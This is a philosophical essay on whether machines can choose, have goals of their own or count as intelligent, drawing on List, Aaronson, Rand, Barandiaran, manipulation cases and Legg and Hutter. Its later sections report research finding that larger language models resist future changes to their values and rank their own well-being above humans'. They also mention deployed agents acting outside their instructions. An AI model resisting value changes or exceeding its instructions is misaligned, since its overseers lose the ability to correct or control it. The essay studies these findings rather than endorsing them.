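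Libet's participants also had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Uri Maoz and colleagues reported in 2019 that a readiness potential appeared when people made an arbitrary choice between two charities, but was absent or much weaker when their choice decided which charity would receive real money. List adds that people can call off a movement after the readiness potential has begun, so he regards it as part of how the brain carries out an action, not as the action's real cause. An experiment on when people flex a wrist provides little evidence about how the woman in Lisbon decided to fly to Oslo.

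### How far physics supports a contrast

Heat and quantum events disturb transistors as well as nerve cells, but engineers design digital circuits to remove the disturbances. A circuit treats any voltage near the low level as a 0 and any voltage near the high level as a 1, so a small error disappears at the next step. Occasionally an error is not removed. In a Belgian election in 2003, a computer in Schaerbeek gave a candidate 4,096 votes too many. Since 4,096 is a power of two, investigators suspected that a single binary digit in its memory had flipped, possibly because of a cosmic ray.

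A digital computer's behavior depends on very little of its exact physical state, whereas a brain has no known layer that filters out all small disturbances. This physical difference is real, but it results from how engineers build computers, and they can change it by adding a random source or by letting some noise through.

The difference is also not enough to support a libertarian view of free will, which requires undetermined events that are also up to the person. No experiment on the brain has found any. If the extra openness of the brain is only noise, it is no more use for choosing than the rounding errors in the server. A determinist can't claim support from physics either, because nobody has shown that the state of a brain fixes its next state.

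### Two levels of description

List thinks that both sides look for openness in the wrong place. He argues that a system can have one possible next state when we describe its particles and several when we describe it as an agent. A system with four exact states, or microstates, is enough to show how:

a1 → b

a2 → c

List calls a system deterministic if any two of its possible histories that agree up to some time also agree ever after. Suppose a system has only two possible histories, "a1, then b" and "a2, then c". They differ from the start, so the system is deterministic. In a coarser description, a1 and a2 both count as A, b counts as B, and c counts as C. The possible histories are then "A, then B" and "A, then C". These agree at first and then diverge, so the same system is indeterministic at this coarser level.

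For the woman in Lisbon, A might be "wants to go to Oslo and has compared the Friday and Saturday fares". Many different brain states would fit this description, and some may lead her to buy Friday's ticket and others Saturday's. If so, her psychological state leaves both purchases open even if each exact brain state allows only one.

List argues that this is the right level for asking what people can do, because "can" always depends on what we hold fixed. We can get from London to Paris by plane or train given the available transport, but perhaps not given a small budget. When we say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we hold fixed his capacities as an agent, not the position of every particle in his body.

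A roulette wheel seems to have the same kind of openness. If we know only that the wheel is spinning and the ball has been thrown in, every number is still possible, although the exact speeds and positions may settle where the ball will land. The thousand answers about Feynman are similar. The user's question is like A, and the batch size is the detail that a coarser description leaves out. If this kind of openness were enough for free will, roulette wheels and busy servers would have free will too.

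List replies that being open is different from being random, and that the difference depends on how our best explanation of the system represents the possibilities. The wheel's numbers are only possible outcomes, because we explain a spin by forces or odds, and it adds nothing to say that the wheel wanted a particular number. The woman's options are possibilities for choice, because we explain her purchase by saying that she had two options and preferred one of them.

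This reply excludes the wheel by relying on goals and preferences rather than on openness. The division into levels then shows at most that determinism does not stop an agent from having options. It can't identify which systems are agents, and it gives no reason to treat people and computers differently. If the best explanation of an LLM agent's purchase also refers to a goal and a set of options, the agent has alternatives in the same sense as the woman does.

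Other critics think the reply does not even secure alternatives for people. *No Easy Compatibilism* (2025) objects that the consequence argument still applies. If the woman's brain is in fact in state a1, she could end up in C only if it had been in a2, which requires a different past, or if a law of nature had failed. List allows for C by holding less of the past fixed. According to the paper, he then gives up the same thing as traditional compatibilists, without defending the move. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, reaches a similar conclusion using a probabilistic model, in which determinism at the physical level makes it impossible for agents to do otherwise at their own level. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* describes an "atomic slit case" in which physical details bear on what an agent can do.

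List rejects the charge that the openness is only our ignorance of the microstate. He answers that indeterminism at the level of agents is a fact about psychological states, and that knowing the microstate would not change it. He adds that there may be no lowest level, and he and Marcus Pivato have described an imaginary but consistent world with infinitely many levels that are alternately deterministic and indeterministic. Both points are fair, but they don't answer *No Easy Compatibilism*, which is about what is open to a woman whose brain is in one particular state, whether or not anyone knows which state it is.

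List accepts that he would be refuted if psychologists found laws by which a person's beliefs, desires and circumstances always allow only one action, because people would then have no alternatives in his sense. He thinks this unlikely, since factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of how people behave. The simple booking program from the start may already be such a case, because whenever it "wants the lowest fare and knows all the fares", it makes the same purchase. An LLM agent with the same goal sometimes buys something else, but it would be strange to call it freer than the program for that reason alone, since the different purchases may just be mistakes.

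### Copying, resetting and rerunning

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, looks for the contrast in whether a system can be copied and rerun. An operator can save a program's complete state, copy it to another machine, return it to an earlier point and run it again. No one can do this with a person. In "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine" (2013), Aaronson suggests there may be a physical reason. According to the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. If people's choices depend on such states in the brain, nobody could copy a person exactly, predict exactly what they will choose, or even give the right odds for each choice. Physicists can, by contrast, give the odds that a radioactive atom will decay in a given time.

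Aaronson presents this as speculation that could turn out false. It would count against his view if engineers built a scanner that could accurately predict people's choices without harming them. One objection is that the weather may be just as impossible to predict, yet nobody thinks a storm is free. Aaronson answers that such unpredictability is necessary for freedom but not sufficient. Another objection concerns an AI program that gets its unpredictability from a gerbil in a box. He replies that we could replace the gerbil with an ordinary random-number generator and the program would work much as before, whereas nobody knows whether the brain has a part that we could replace so easily.

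The gerbil example shows that the proposal has little to do with choosing. If anatomists found that all the brain's unpredictability came from one small region, and that a random-number generator could replace it, we would hardly conclude that nobody had ever made a choice. And if someone made a perfect copy of the woman, and both women bought the Friday ticket for the same reasons, it is hard to see why the copy's existence would mean that the original had not acted.

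A more serious worry is that users can reset an LLM to an earlier point in a conversation and try different prompts until it responds as they want. A salesman with this power could return a customer to the start of their conversation and try one pitch after another until she bought something. She would be much easier to manipulate than an ordinary customer, and we might hold her less responsible for the purchase, but she would still be weighing up each pitch when she heard it.

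The contrast also doesn't apply to everything people might build. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has proposed "mortal computation", in which a machine's abilities depend on the peculiarities of one piece of hardware and are lost when it breaks. Nobody could simply copy them to another device. Aaronson's contrast therefore supports at most a claim about digital computers, and a libertarian who wants to deny free will to every artefact needs another argument.

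### Brains as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue from mathematics. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and they do not appeal to a soul. In outline, their argument is:

1. To build a machine with an intelligence comparable to ours, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, they would need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
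3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. So a machine with an intelligence comparable to ours is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith compare such a machine to a perpetual motion machine, and they make the same claim about a machine with the general intelligence of a crow. They say mathematicians would need discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus to overcome the obstacle.

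Landgrebe and Smith's argument, even if sound, is about intelligence and not about choice. They think no model can capture the turbulence in a river, for example, but the river doesn't choose where to flow. So a system's complexity does not make it an agent, and to use the argument against machine agency, one would have to show that agency requires the kind of intelligence Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

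The second premise confuses predicting a system with producing something that behaves like it. Meteorologists can't predict the weather on a given afternoon three months from now, but their programs can generate realistic weather for an afternoon. Similarly, a machine does not have to predict what the woman in Lisbon will say next to hold a conversation as well as she does. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a realistic imitation will eventually fail in a new situation. That may be true of a particular machine, but it has to be tested.

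Adler's aeroplane example casts doubt on the first premise, since engineers achieved flight without copying a bird. Landgrebe and Smith consider other routes to general intelligence but reject them. In 2024, the computer scientist William Rapaport objected to the third premise. He argued that Landgrebe and Smith had shown only that the task is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, and that a machine may not need a perfect model of the brain.

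Later events also count against part of the book. It came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and in one section Landgrebe and Smith explain why "conversation machines are doomed to fail". Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their developers did not first build a model of the human nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that their standard is coping with the world about as well as people do, which takes more than fluent conversation. But they had also held that a machine would need to master language to meet that standard, and that no machine would. The progress since then is therefore evidence against the mathematical obstacle on which their whole argument depends.

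## Whether a machine's goals can be its own

Even if a machine understood concepts and chose between options as well as people do, a critic could still say that it acts only for other people's ends. A booking system, for example, looks for a cheap fare because a user asked for one, and it does what users ask because a company trained it to. In *Natural Intelligence Creates Information; AI Processes It* (2025), the engineer Glauco Amigo argues that every decision an AI system appears to make comes from its designers, deployers and users. He argues that telling a machine to choose its own goals would not change this, because people would have given it that goal too.

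The objection resembles Lovelace's, except that it concerns a machine's purposes rather than its results. Amigo supports it with a theorem about algorithmic information, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. A million zeros contain very little of it, because a short program can print them, while the record of a million coin tosses usually contains about a million bits. If K stands for this length and a program f turns an input x into an output f(x), then:

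K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c

Here c depends only on the program, so a computer's output contains no more information than its program and input supply. Amigo thinks free human choices, by contrast, create new information.

The theorem is correct, but it is about how far a text can be compressed, which has little to do with whose goal produced it. A device that counts radioactive decays can add any amount of information, and it has no goals. Amigo replies that such novelty does not come from reasons. That is true, but it means that what matters is the reasons, not the quantity of information. When the woman in Lisbon picks the cheapest ticket, she adds almost no information to the list of fares, yet the choice may be entirely hers.

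### Origin, revision and stake

People who say that a goal is someone's own may have any of three things in mind:

- Origin: the goal came from her and not from anyone else.
- Revision: she can examine the goal, and change it or give it up.
- Stake: things can go well or badly for her depending on whether she achieves it.

These can come apart:

| Case | Where the goal came from | Can it revise the goal? | Is anything at stake for it? |
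|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | The person who set it | No | No |
| Booking system | The user's request and the company's training | Mostly only the means | No clear sign of it |
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Evolution | No | Its survival |
| Woman who wants to be a doctor | Genes, upbringing and her earlier choices | Yes | Yes |

Where a goal comes from matters less than the objection suggests. If the woman in Lisbon wants to see Oslo only because a friend recommended it, the wish is still hers once she has thought about it and adopted it. Amigo's point about being told to choose your own goals also applies to children whose parents tell them to think for themselves. A daughter who takes this advice and turns down law school relies on tastes and standards that she did not choose either. To choose those, she would need earlier standards, and so on back to her birth.

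The ability to revise a goal is a better test of whether that goal is one's own, and Frankfurt's wantons lack this ability. An engineer could let a machine rewrite its main goal, but the machine would evaluate any change by the goals it already had. If its only goal were to find cheap fares, it would have no reason to drop that goal. The woman can give up going to Oslo because she also wants to save money and see her mother. Revising a goal therefore requires other goals that can conflict with it, and engineers could give a machine several.

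### Rand's indestructible robot

Ayn Rand thought that nothing could have goals unless it had something to lose. In "The Objectivist Ethics", in a passage reproduced by the Ayn Rand Institute, she imagines a robot that moves and acts but that nothing can change, damage or destroy. It would have nothing to gain or lose, she says, and so "could have no interests and no goals". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

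1. Only something that faces an alternative can have values.
2. The fundamental alternative is between existing and not existing, and only living things face it.
3. So only living things can have values or goals.

Rand's example of an immortal robot does not apply directly to real robots, which rust and run out of power. The Atlas Society's *immortality and value*, which defends Rand's ethics, explains that she used immortal beings to clarify what it is to be alive, without supposing that they were possible. To deny that a robot that can break has goals of its own, she has to claim that only living things face the alternative of existing or not.

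The philosopher Michael Huemer, in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"*, finds no interpretation that makes that claim true. A house can burn down, and though its matter survives the fire, so does the matter of a body after death. A cloud even has to keep absorbing water to go on existing. Rand's defenders can answer that a cloud does nothing to get the water, whereas life is a process of "self-sustaining and self-generated action". This difference is real, but it excludes machines only if they cannot sustain themselves.

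Huemer also doubts that values require alternatives. If he were certain to receive a million dollars tomorrow whatever he did, the money would still be valuable to him. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) argues that an indestructible robot with human abilities would still have values and motivation. For example, it might want to know whether anything lives under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa, and its search could fail even though nothing could harm the robot.

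Rand could ask why such a robot would care about Europa. She thinks that valuing in people begins with the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, and that the standard for this capacity is the person's life. But she also says that people choose neither the capacity nor its standard. A follower of Rand therefore cannot dismiss a machine's goals merely because the machine did not choose them.

### Metabolism and norms

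Hans Jonas developed the connection between life and purpose in "Biological Foundations of Individuality" (1968). An organism, unlike a stone, has to keep taking in material and rebuilding itself to go on existing. Jonas concluded that existing is a goal that belongs to the organism itself. An artefact, by contrast, counts as one thing because people treat it as one.

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), turn this idea into three conditions for being an agent:

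- Individuality: the system produces and maintains itself as a distinct unit, so no observer has to decide where it ends.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms that arise from its own organisation, so it can succeed or fail by its own standards.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. A tremor in someone with Parkinson's disease comes from the person's own body but serves none of their norms, so it is not an action. A kitten needs warmth, but its mother provides it, so the kitten is not the agent in that exchange.

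Being an active source is harder to define than it looks. It cannot mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Barandiaran and his colleagues describe it with three equations, given here in simplified form, in which S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

F and G describe how the agent and the environment affect each other under certain conditions, one of which is p. The last equation means that the agent sometimes changes p. A diver in mid-air falls just like someone who slipped, but her leap changed the conditions from standing on a rock to falling through the air. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that modellers often have to choose whether to treat something as a condition or as part of the state, so we cannot identify agents from the equations alone.

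Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the conditions to LLMs in *Transforming Agency*. They call an LLM a "library-that-talks" and argue that its activity does not produce or even directly affect the LLM, that the LLM generates no norms or goals, and that it only partly counts as the source of its interactions.

### A robot that maintains itself

Barandiaran and colleagues would not count a robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, because they exclude systems that satisfy only norms imposed from outside. The robot returns to its charger when its battery runs low, which looks a little like eating, but it can lie in a cupboard for a year without falling apart, and engineers chose the battery level at which it turns back.

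A robot on a remote island might dig up ore, make all its own parts and the tools for making them, and break down within weeks if it stopped. Each of its processes would depend on the others, and its organisation would determine what counted as failure. The robot would seem to meet all three conditions even though engineers had designed it. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and their definition has no condition about who started the system. Their account therefore counts against today's LLMs being agents, but not against everything people might build.

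The test also doesn't separate people from machines in the way the argument against machine agency requires. Bacteria pass it, so it separates organisms from present-day machines. Anyone who relies on it has to say that the woman in Lisbon shares the crucial property with a bacterium, which grasps no concepts and does not choose freely.

Survival is also a poor guide to what people want. A hunger striker risks her life for a cause that is still her own. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that norms can also come from the need to maintain habits or coherent behaviour. But a pattern of behaviour does not have to be chemical. If self-sustaining habits can be a source of norms, a defender of this view needs a further reason to say that software could never have such habits.

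### People whom others have designed

Philosophers of free will have imagined cases of people whose goals come from someone else. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes the best-known examples. In Alfred Mele's example, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe, and she creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about.

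Derk Pereboom uses four versions of a story in which Professor Plum kills White:

1. Neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum's reasoning strongly egoistic, and he decides to kill White.
2. They program him in advance to reason in this way later.
3. He grows up in an egoistic society that gives him the same tendencies.
4. He acquires them in an ordinary deterministic world, where nobody manipulates him.

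Plum meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every version. His decision responds to reasons, for example, and fits his desires about his own desires. Pereboom argues that no step from one version to the next makes a relevant difference, so if Plum is not responsible when the scientists press the button, he is not responsible in the ordinary deterministic world either.

This argument moves in steps from the programmed Plum, who resembles a machine, to an ordinary determined person. Critics of machine agency may like the first case, but to exclude only machines they have to find a relevant difference between that case and a later one.

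One reply is that a person's history matters. Mele imagines Sally, a gentle woman whose values psychologists erase overnight and replace with those of a killer called Chuck. Chuck had deliberately made himself wholehearted about cruelty. Many people would hold Chuck responsible for a murder but not Sally, although the two now have similar values. A natural explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to shape her own character. This explanation does not apply to Ernie, who had no abilities to bypass when Diana made him. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* reports that Fischer accepts this result. He thinks Plum can be responsible if the scientists did all their work at the start of his life, but not if they intervene directly when he decides.

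Frankfurt replied instead that responsibility depends only on a person's present state, however she came to be in it. Sally would then be as responsible as Chuck, which many people find hard to believe. Michael McKenna makes this easier to accept by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. An open-minded person does not yet know whether Plum is responsible in the ordinary deterministic world. If the differences between the cases don't affect responsibility, she should be equally unsure about the Plum who is manipulated with a button.

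In one variation on Sally's story, an electromagnetic storm changes a woman's values. If she seems no more responsible than Sally, the problem does not depend on someone else's plan. In another variation, a woman is manipulated but her choice of victim is undetermined, and she still does not seem responsible. So the problem does not depend on determinism, and libertarians have to explain it too.

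### Training as a real case of design

An LLM's original training is probably the closest thing we have to Diana's creation of Ernie. Developers choose the text and feedback with certain behaviour in mind, before the model has any values to override. But unlike Diana, who knows exactly what Ernie will do, they have to test the model to find out how it behaves. Retraining a finished model is more like what happened to Sally, if the model already had values of its own.

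If history matters because manipulation can bypass someone's capacities, a model's original training seems no worse than Ernie's case, though later retraining might be. If only present capacities matter, training is irrelevant. The fact that people trained a model doesn't show, on either view, that none of its goals are its own.

Developers' purpose in building a machine makes little difference to whether its goals are its own. Some parents have selected an embryo so that the child could donate cells to a sick sibling, but the child can still grow up with goals unrelated to that purpose. Developers do have more control over a model than parents have over a child, because they can retrain it or switch it off. That control may explain whose goals prevail, but it doesn't imply that the model has no goals, since a prisoner still has goals even though guards control most of what she does.

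People choose neither their genes nor their upbringing. The philosopher Mickelson argues that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself in the way that freedom requires, rather than because of deterministic laws. Mickelson accepts that this makes free will impossible for anyone. So a critic who requires a machine to be the ultimate source of its goals sets a condition that no human can meet.

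### Preferences that nobody specified

Some researchers believe that LLMs have already formed values their developers did not intend. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They asked each question in both orders and fitted a score to every outcome. If the score of an outcome x varies around an average μx with variance σx², and likewise for y, then:

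P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

These scores fitted the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in fewer than 1% of the sampled triples. When they answered open-ended questions, they named their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, although Mazeika and colleagues do not claim that today's models actively resist such changes.

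Nobody seems to have written these preferences into the models, but the preferences may still have come from outside them. Larger models had preferences that resembled one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because their training data overlaps. A child similarly picks up her accent from other people without anyone deciding what it will be.

The preferences may also depend on how researchers ask. If they average over both orders of the options, a model that always picks the first one listed looks indifferent. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a choice between individual and group interests in two logically equivalent forms. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one form and 68.8% in the other. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between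 short-term and long-term options. Changing the scenario shifted some models' choices by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected others.

People's choices also depend on wording. In a 1981 study by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 72% of participants preferred the safer of two responses to a disease when the question described the outcomes in terms of lives saved, but only 22% did when it described the same outcomes in terms of deaths. Sensitivity to wording is therefore evidence against having a precise ranking of options, but not against having preferences at all.

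Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raise a more serious problem. They first confirmed that seven newer models chose consistently, with fitted scores that predicted 94% of choices they had held back. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Three other language models compared the texts without seeing the promises. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompt:

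| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the former |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a strong effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but the chance of getting something they had said they preferred made no measurable difference. They may not have believed in the sponsor. But their writing got worse when the prompt promised a harmful outcome, so they did not simply ignore its promises. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the values that affected the writing were probably ones that people had put there on purpose.

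On List's account, an agent's desires have to make the difference to what it does, and in this experiment the measured preferences did not. But the result covers only the quality of writing. Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their refusals. A person may also sincerely prefer one charity to another without writing a better essay for it. For now, there is good evidence that models choose consistently between outcomes when asked, but only weak evidence that they pursue those outcomes the rest of the time.

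### Acting outside instructions

Deployed agents have sometimes acted outside their instructions, but this alone does not show that they had goals of their own. An agent may have misread its instructions, or its training may have rewarded something slightly different from what the developers wanted. It may also be pursuing the goal it was given by means that nobody allowed, like an employee who breaks a company rule to close a sale.

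Better evidence would be a goal that stayed the same across different tasks and wordings. The agent would find another route when someone blocked the usual one, stop once it had achieved the goal, and give up some success at its assigned task to pursue it. The goal might still have come from training, but so do many human goals. Neither following nor breaking instructions proves much about whether a goal is the agent's own. A nurse may do everything the doctor asks because she wants her patients to recover, and that goal is her own.

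## Intelligence defined as achieving goals across environments

A system can be good at achieving goals whether or not the goals are its own. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence by this ability. They looked for what ten earlier definitions, mostly by psychologists, had in common, and concluded: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Defenders of the argument against machine agency object to this single scale of intelligence.

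### The formula

Legg and Hutter also wrote the definition as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Its symbols have these meanings:

- π is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. In the formula, an agent is nothing more than its policy.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any history. A reward is a number for how well things are going, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.
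- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy collects in the environment on average. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it, as in Amigo's theorem.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
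- Σ means adding up the results for all the environments that a computer could simulate.
- Υ(π), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. If someone asks us to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, we say 10. A formula with fourth powers fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would expect that answer. With this weighting, an agent scores higher on average if it starts with the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen.

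Suppose there were only three environments. A specialist is perfect in one of them and useless in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three:

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's V | Generalist's V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C | 5 | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Υ | | | 0.25 | 0.284 |

The generalist is slightly more intelligent by this measure. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. If another language had a very short command for environment A, so that A's K was 1 and its weight 0.5, the specialist would score 0.5 and the generalist 0.459, reversing their order without any change in either agent.

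Switching languages changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between them. This hardly matters for an environment that takes a million bits to describe, but in the example one bit was enough to matter. Legg and Hutter expect the choice between simple languages to make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent machines, but they admit they have no elegant solution.

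Nobody can calculate Υ for a real system, because no program can work out K in every case. The formula therefore defines intelligence but can't be used to test for it, though it can rank some simple agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, would score very low because it could only play chess. A program that only recorded which actions had earned rewards would score higher, because it could exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

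### Policies and free will

A policy specifies only which action an agent takes after each history, or the probability of each action. Legg and Hutter let a policy be anything that turns histories into actions, even "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". Two agents with the same policy get the same score, even if only one of them could have done otherwise.

The formula also implies that choosing actions at random never raises the best possible score. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. An agent that always guesses 1 is right half the time, while one that guesses 0, 1 or 2 at random is right a third of the time.

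Similarly, for every random policy, some deterministic policy scores at least as well. Suppose we make all the random policy's draws before the start, by drawing one action for every history that could arise and writing it in a book. If the agent then follows the book, every outcome is as likely as if it had drawn an action at each step. Each possible book is a deterministic policy, because it contains exactly one action for each history. The random policy's score is therefore the average of all the possible books' scores, weighted by how likely each book is. An average can't be higher than every number that goes into it, so at least one book scores as well as the random policy or better.

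This argument works for the total score as well as for a single environment, because Υ is a weighted sum. It provides no method for finding a good book, and such a book might be far too long for anyone to write. A book can be flexible, since it can contain a different action for every situation.

Free will as libertarians understand it, if people have it, does not raise their score under this definition. If the woman in Lisbon has some probability of buying Friday's ticket and some probability of buying Saturday's, those probabilities are part of her policy, whatever their source, and some deterministic policy scores at least as high. A libertarian could follow Aaronson and say that her choices have no definite probabilities, but then she has no policy for the formula to score.

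In the formula, an environment responds only to what the agent has done so far, but some opponents respond to the policy itself, and against them the averaging argument fails. Suppose a player hides a coin in one hand, and her opponent has read her plan. He finds the coin every time if the plan is deterministic, but only half the time if she plans to choose the hand by tossing another coin. The argument fails here because replacing the random plan with a fixed one also changes what the opponent does.

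An opponent who has only studied the player's past moves does not create this problem. If he guesses by a fixed rule, some fixed sequence of hands would fool him every time. Even against an opponent who can read the player's plans, the player needs only a source of random numbers, which engineers can easily give to a machine.

### Legg and Hutter's replies to their critics

Some people told Legg and Hutter that the definition was obviously wrong, but none could explain why, even when one of the two men chased a critic out of a conference and down the street to ask. Others said it was obviously right and that everybody already knew it.

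Legg and Hutter mostly answer more specific objections by saying that they care about what a system can do. Searle argued that a system could give all the right answers without understanding them. They reply that if understanding does not affect performance, it has no practical importance to them. If it does, Υ already measures it in part, because Υ covers performance in every environment. They say the same about consciousness, creativity, free will and the soul. They do not deny that these things exist, but hold that they matter for building capable machines only if they affect performance.

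Another objection is that a computer may not be able to simulate the real world, perhaps because people have free will. Legg and Hutter reply that standard physics contains no law that a computer could not simulate in principle. Even if physicists found such a law, a machine that could cope with a wide range of computable environments would probably still do well in most situations.

Legg and Hutter also describe a discovery that would favour their critics. Suppose someone proved that no machine anyone could build would ever score above a certain limit, and that people scored above it. That would prove that humans have some element that improves their performance and that no computer can reproduce. Nobody has proved either claim. Legg and Hutter are not even sure that people would score especially well, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information.

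### Abraham on intelligence without choice

In his column *What Is Intelligence?*, Michael Abraham, a rabbi who often writes on philosophy, claims that a being without free choice has no intelligence. He begins with the example of water, whose movement follows equations that physicists can solve only in trivial cases. If intelligence were skill in solving difficult problems, he argues, water would be more intelligent than any physicist, because it takes the right path every time.

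A mathematician objected that water solves only one problem. Abraham replied that if breadth were all that water lacked, it would still have high but narrow intelligence. Abraham also argued that water does cope with many conditions, such as a bathtub, a river, or an ocean with a whale in it.

Legg and Hutter's definition does not have this consequence. Equations describe how water moves, but water does not adjust its movement to reach a goal. In another of their examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then receive a much larger one for sliding down. An agent that looks two steps ahead will climb. Water would stay at the bottom whatever the rewards were. Its score would be close to zero, but not zero, because some environments give rewards no matter what an agent does.

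Abraham himself proposes that a being is intelligent only if it can choose freely how to approach a problem, and that its intelligence then depends on how often it chooses correctly. He argues that computers, including those that run neural networks, cannot choose freely, so any intelligence in their answers belongs to the programmer. He compares them to someone who moves his hand in his sleep and happens to write the solution to an equation.

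Legg and Hutter would not call the sleeper intelligent either. They imagine a game in which saying "yes" earns $10 in each of the first twelve rounds but gets the player shot in the thirteenth. Someone too dim to notice the pattern might say "no" in the thirteenth round and survive, but only by luck. V is an average over everything that might happen, so a single lucky success adds very little to it. A computer that solves equations day after day differs from the sleeper because it succeeds repeatedly.

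Abraham's condition is also hard to apply. In 2016, a reader asked how we know that Einstein's genius came from free judgment rather than from an inborn gift. Abraham replied that we assume it, as we do with anyone else. He doubts that a brilliant footballer shows intelligence in the same way, because the player acts too fast to deliberate, but he calls this only an impression. If we can assume that Einstein had free judgment, we do not infer it from his theories, and we could not infer from a machine's theories that the machine lacks it.

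He then uses his definition to argue against determinism, reasoning that people are intelligent and intelligence requires free judgment, so people are not determined. Another reader pointed out that a determinist can reject the definition instead. That seems right, because someone who thinks Einstein was intelligent, and then learns that physics determined all his thoughts, will probably still think he was more intelligent than a stone.

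### A table of answers

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a conversation only by finding the conversation so far in an enormous table and printing the reply stored there. It would pass Turing's test, but it hardly seems intelligent, and few people would say it understood anything.

Such a machine could not exist. If the other speaker could say any of 1,000 things at each of 40 turns, the table would need about 10¹²⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block's argument is about what intelligence is, so an imaginary machine is enough for it.

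The objection applies especially clearly to Υ because a deterministic policy is a table that pairs each history with an action, just as Block's machine pairs each conversation with a reply. If a person and a table always did the same things, they would have the same policy and the same Υ. Legg and Hutter accept this. They do not care whether a machine is clever or "absurdly inefficient" internally, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

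Block is right that a high score does not logically guarantee understanding. His table gives less reason to doubt the abilities of real machines, because a real machine has room for only a tiny fraction of the possible histories. If it does well in situations that neither it nor its designers have met, it must use methods that apply to many cases. David Dowe has suggested that Turing's test also require the machine to represent its subject in compressed form, which would exclude the table. Whether a compressed representation amounts to a concept depends on the account of concepts, and the experiments that swapped "France" for "China" inside a model are better evidence about that than any score.

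### Skill and the speed of learning

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, objects to measuring intelligence by skill. In "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), he argued that developers can give a system skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Suppose two people with the same prior experience pass the same driving test, one after ten lessons and the other after two hundred. They now drive equally well, but the first learned far more efficiently.

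Legg and Hutter see no reason to include computational efficiency in the definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, we would not think it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But Υ does partly measure another kind of efficiency, how quickly an agent learns from experience, because an agent loses rewards while it is still finding out what to do.

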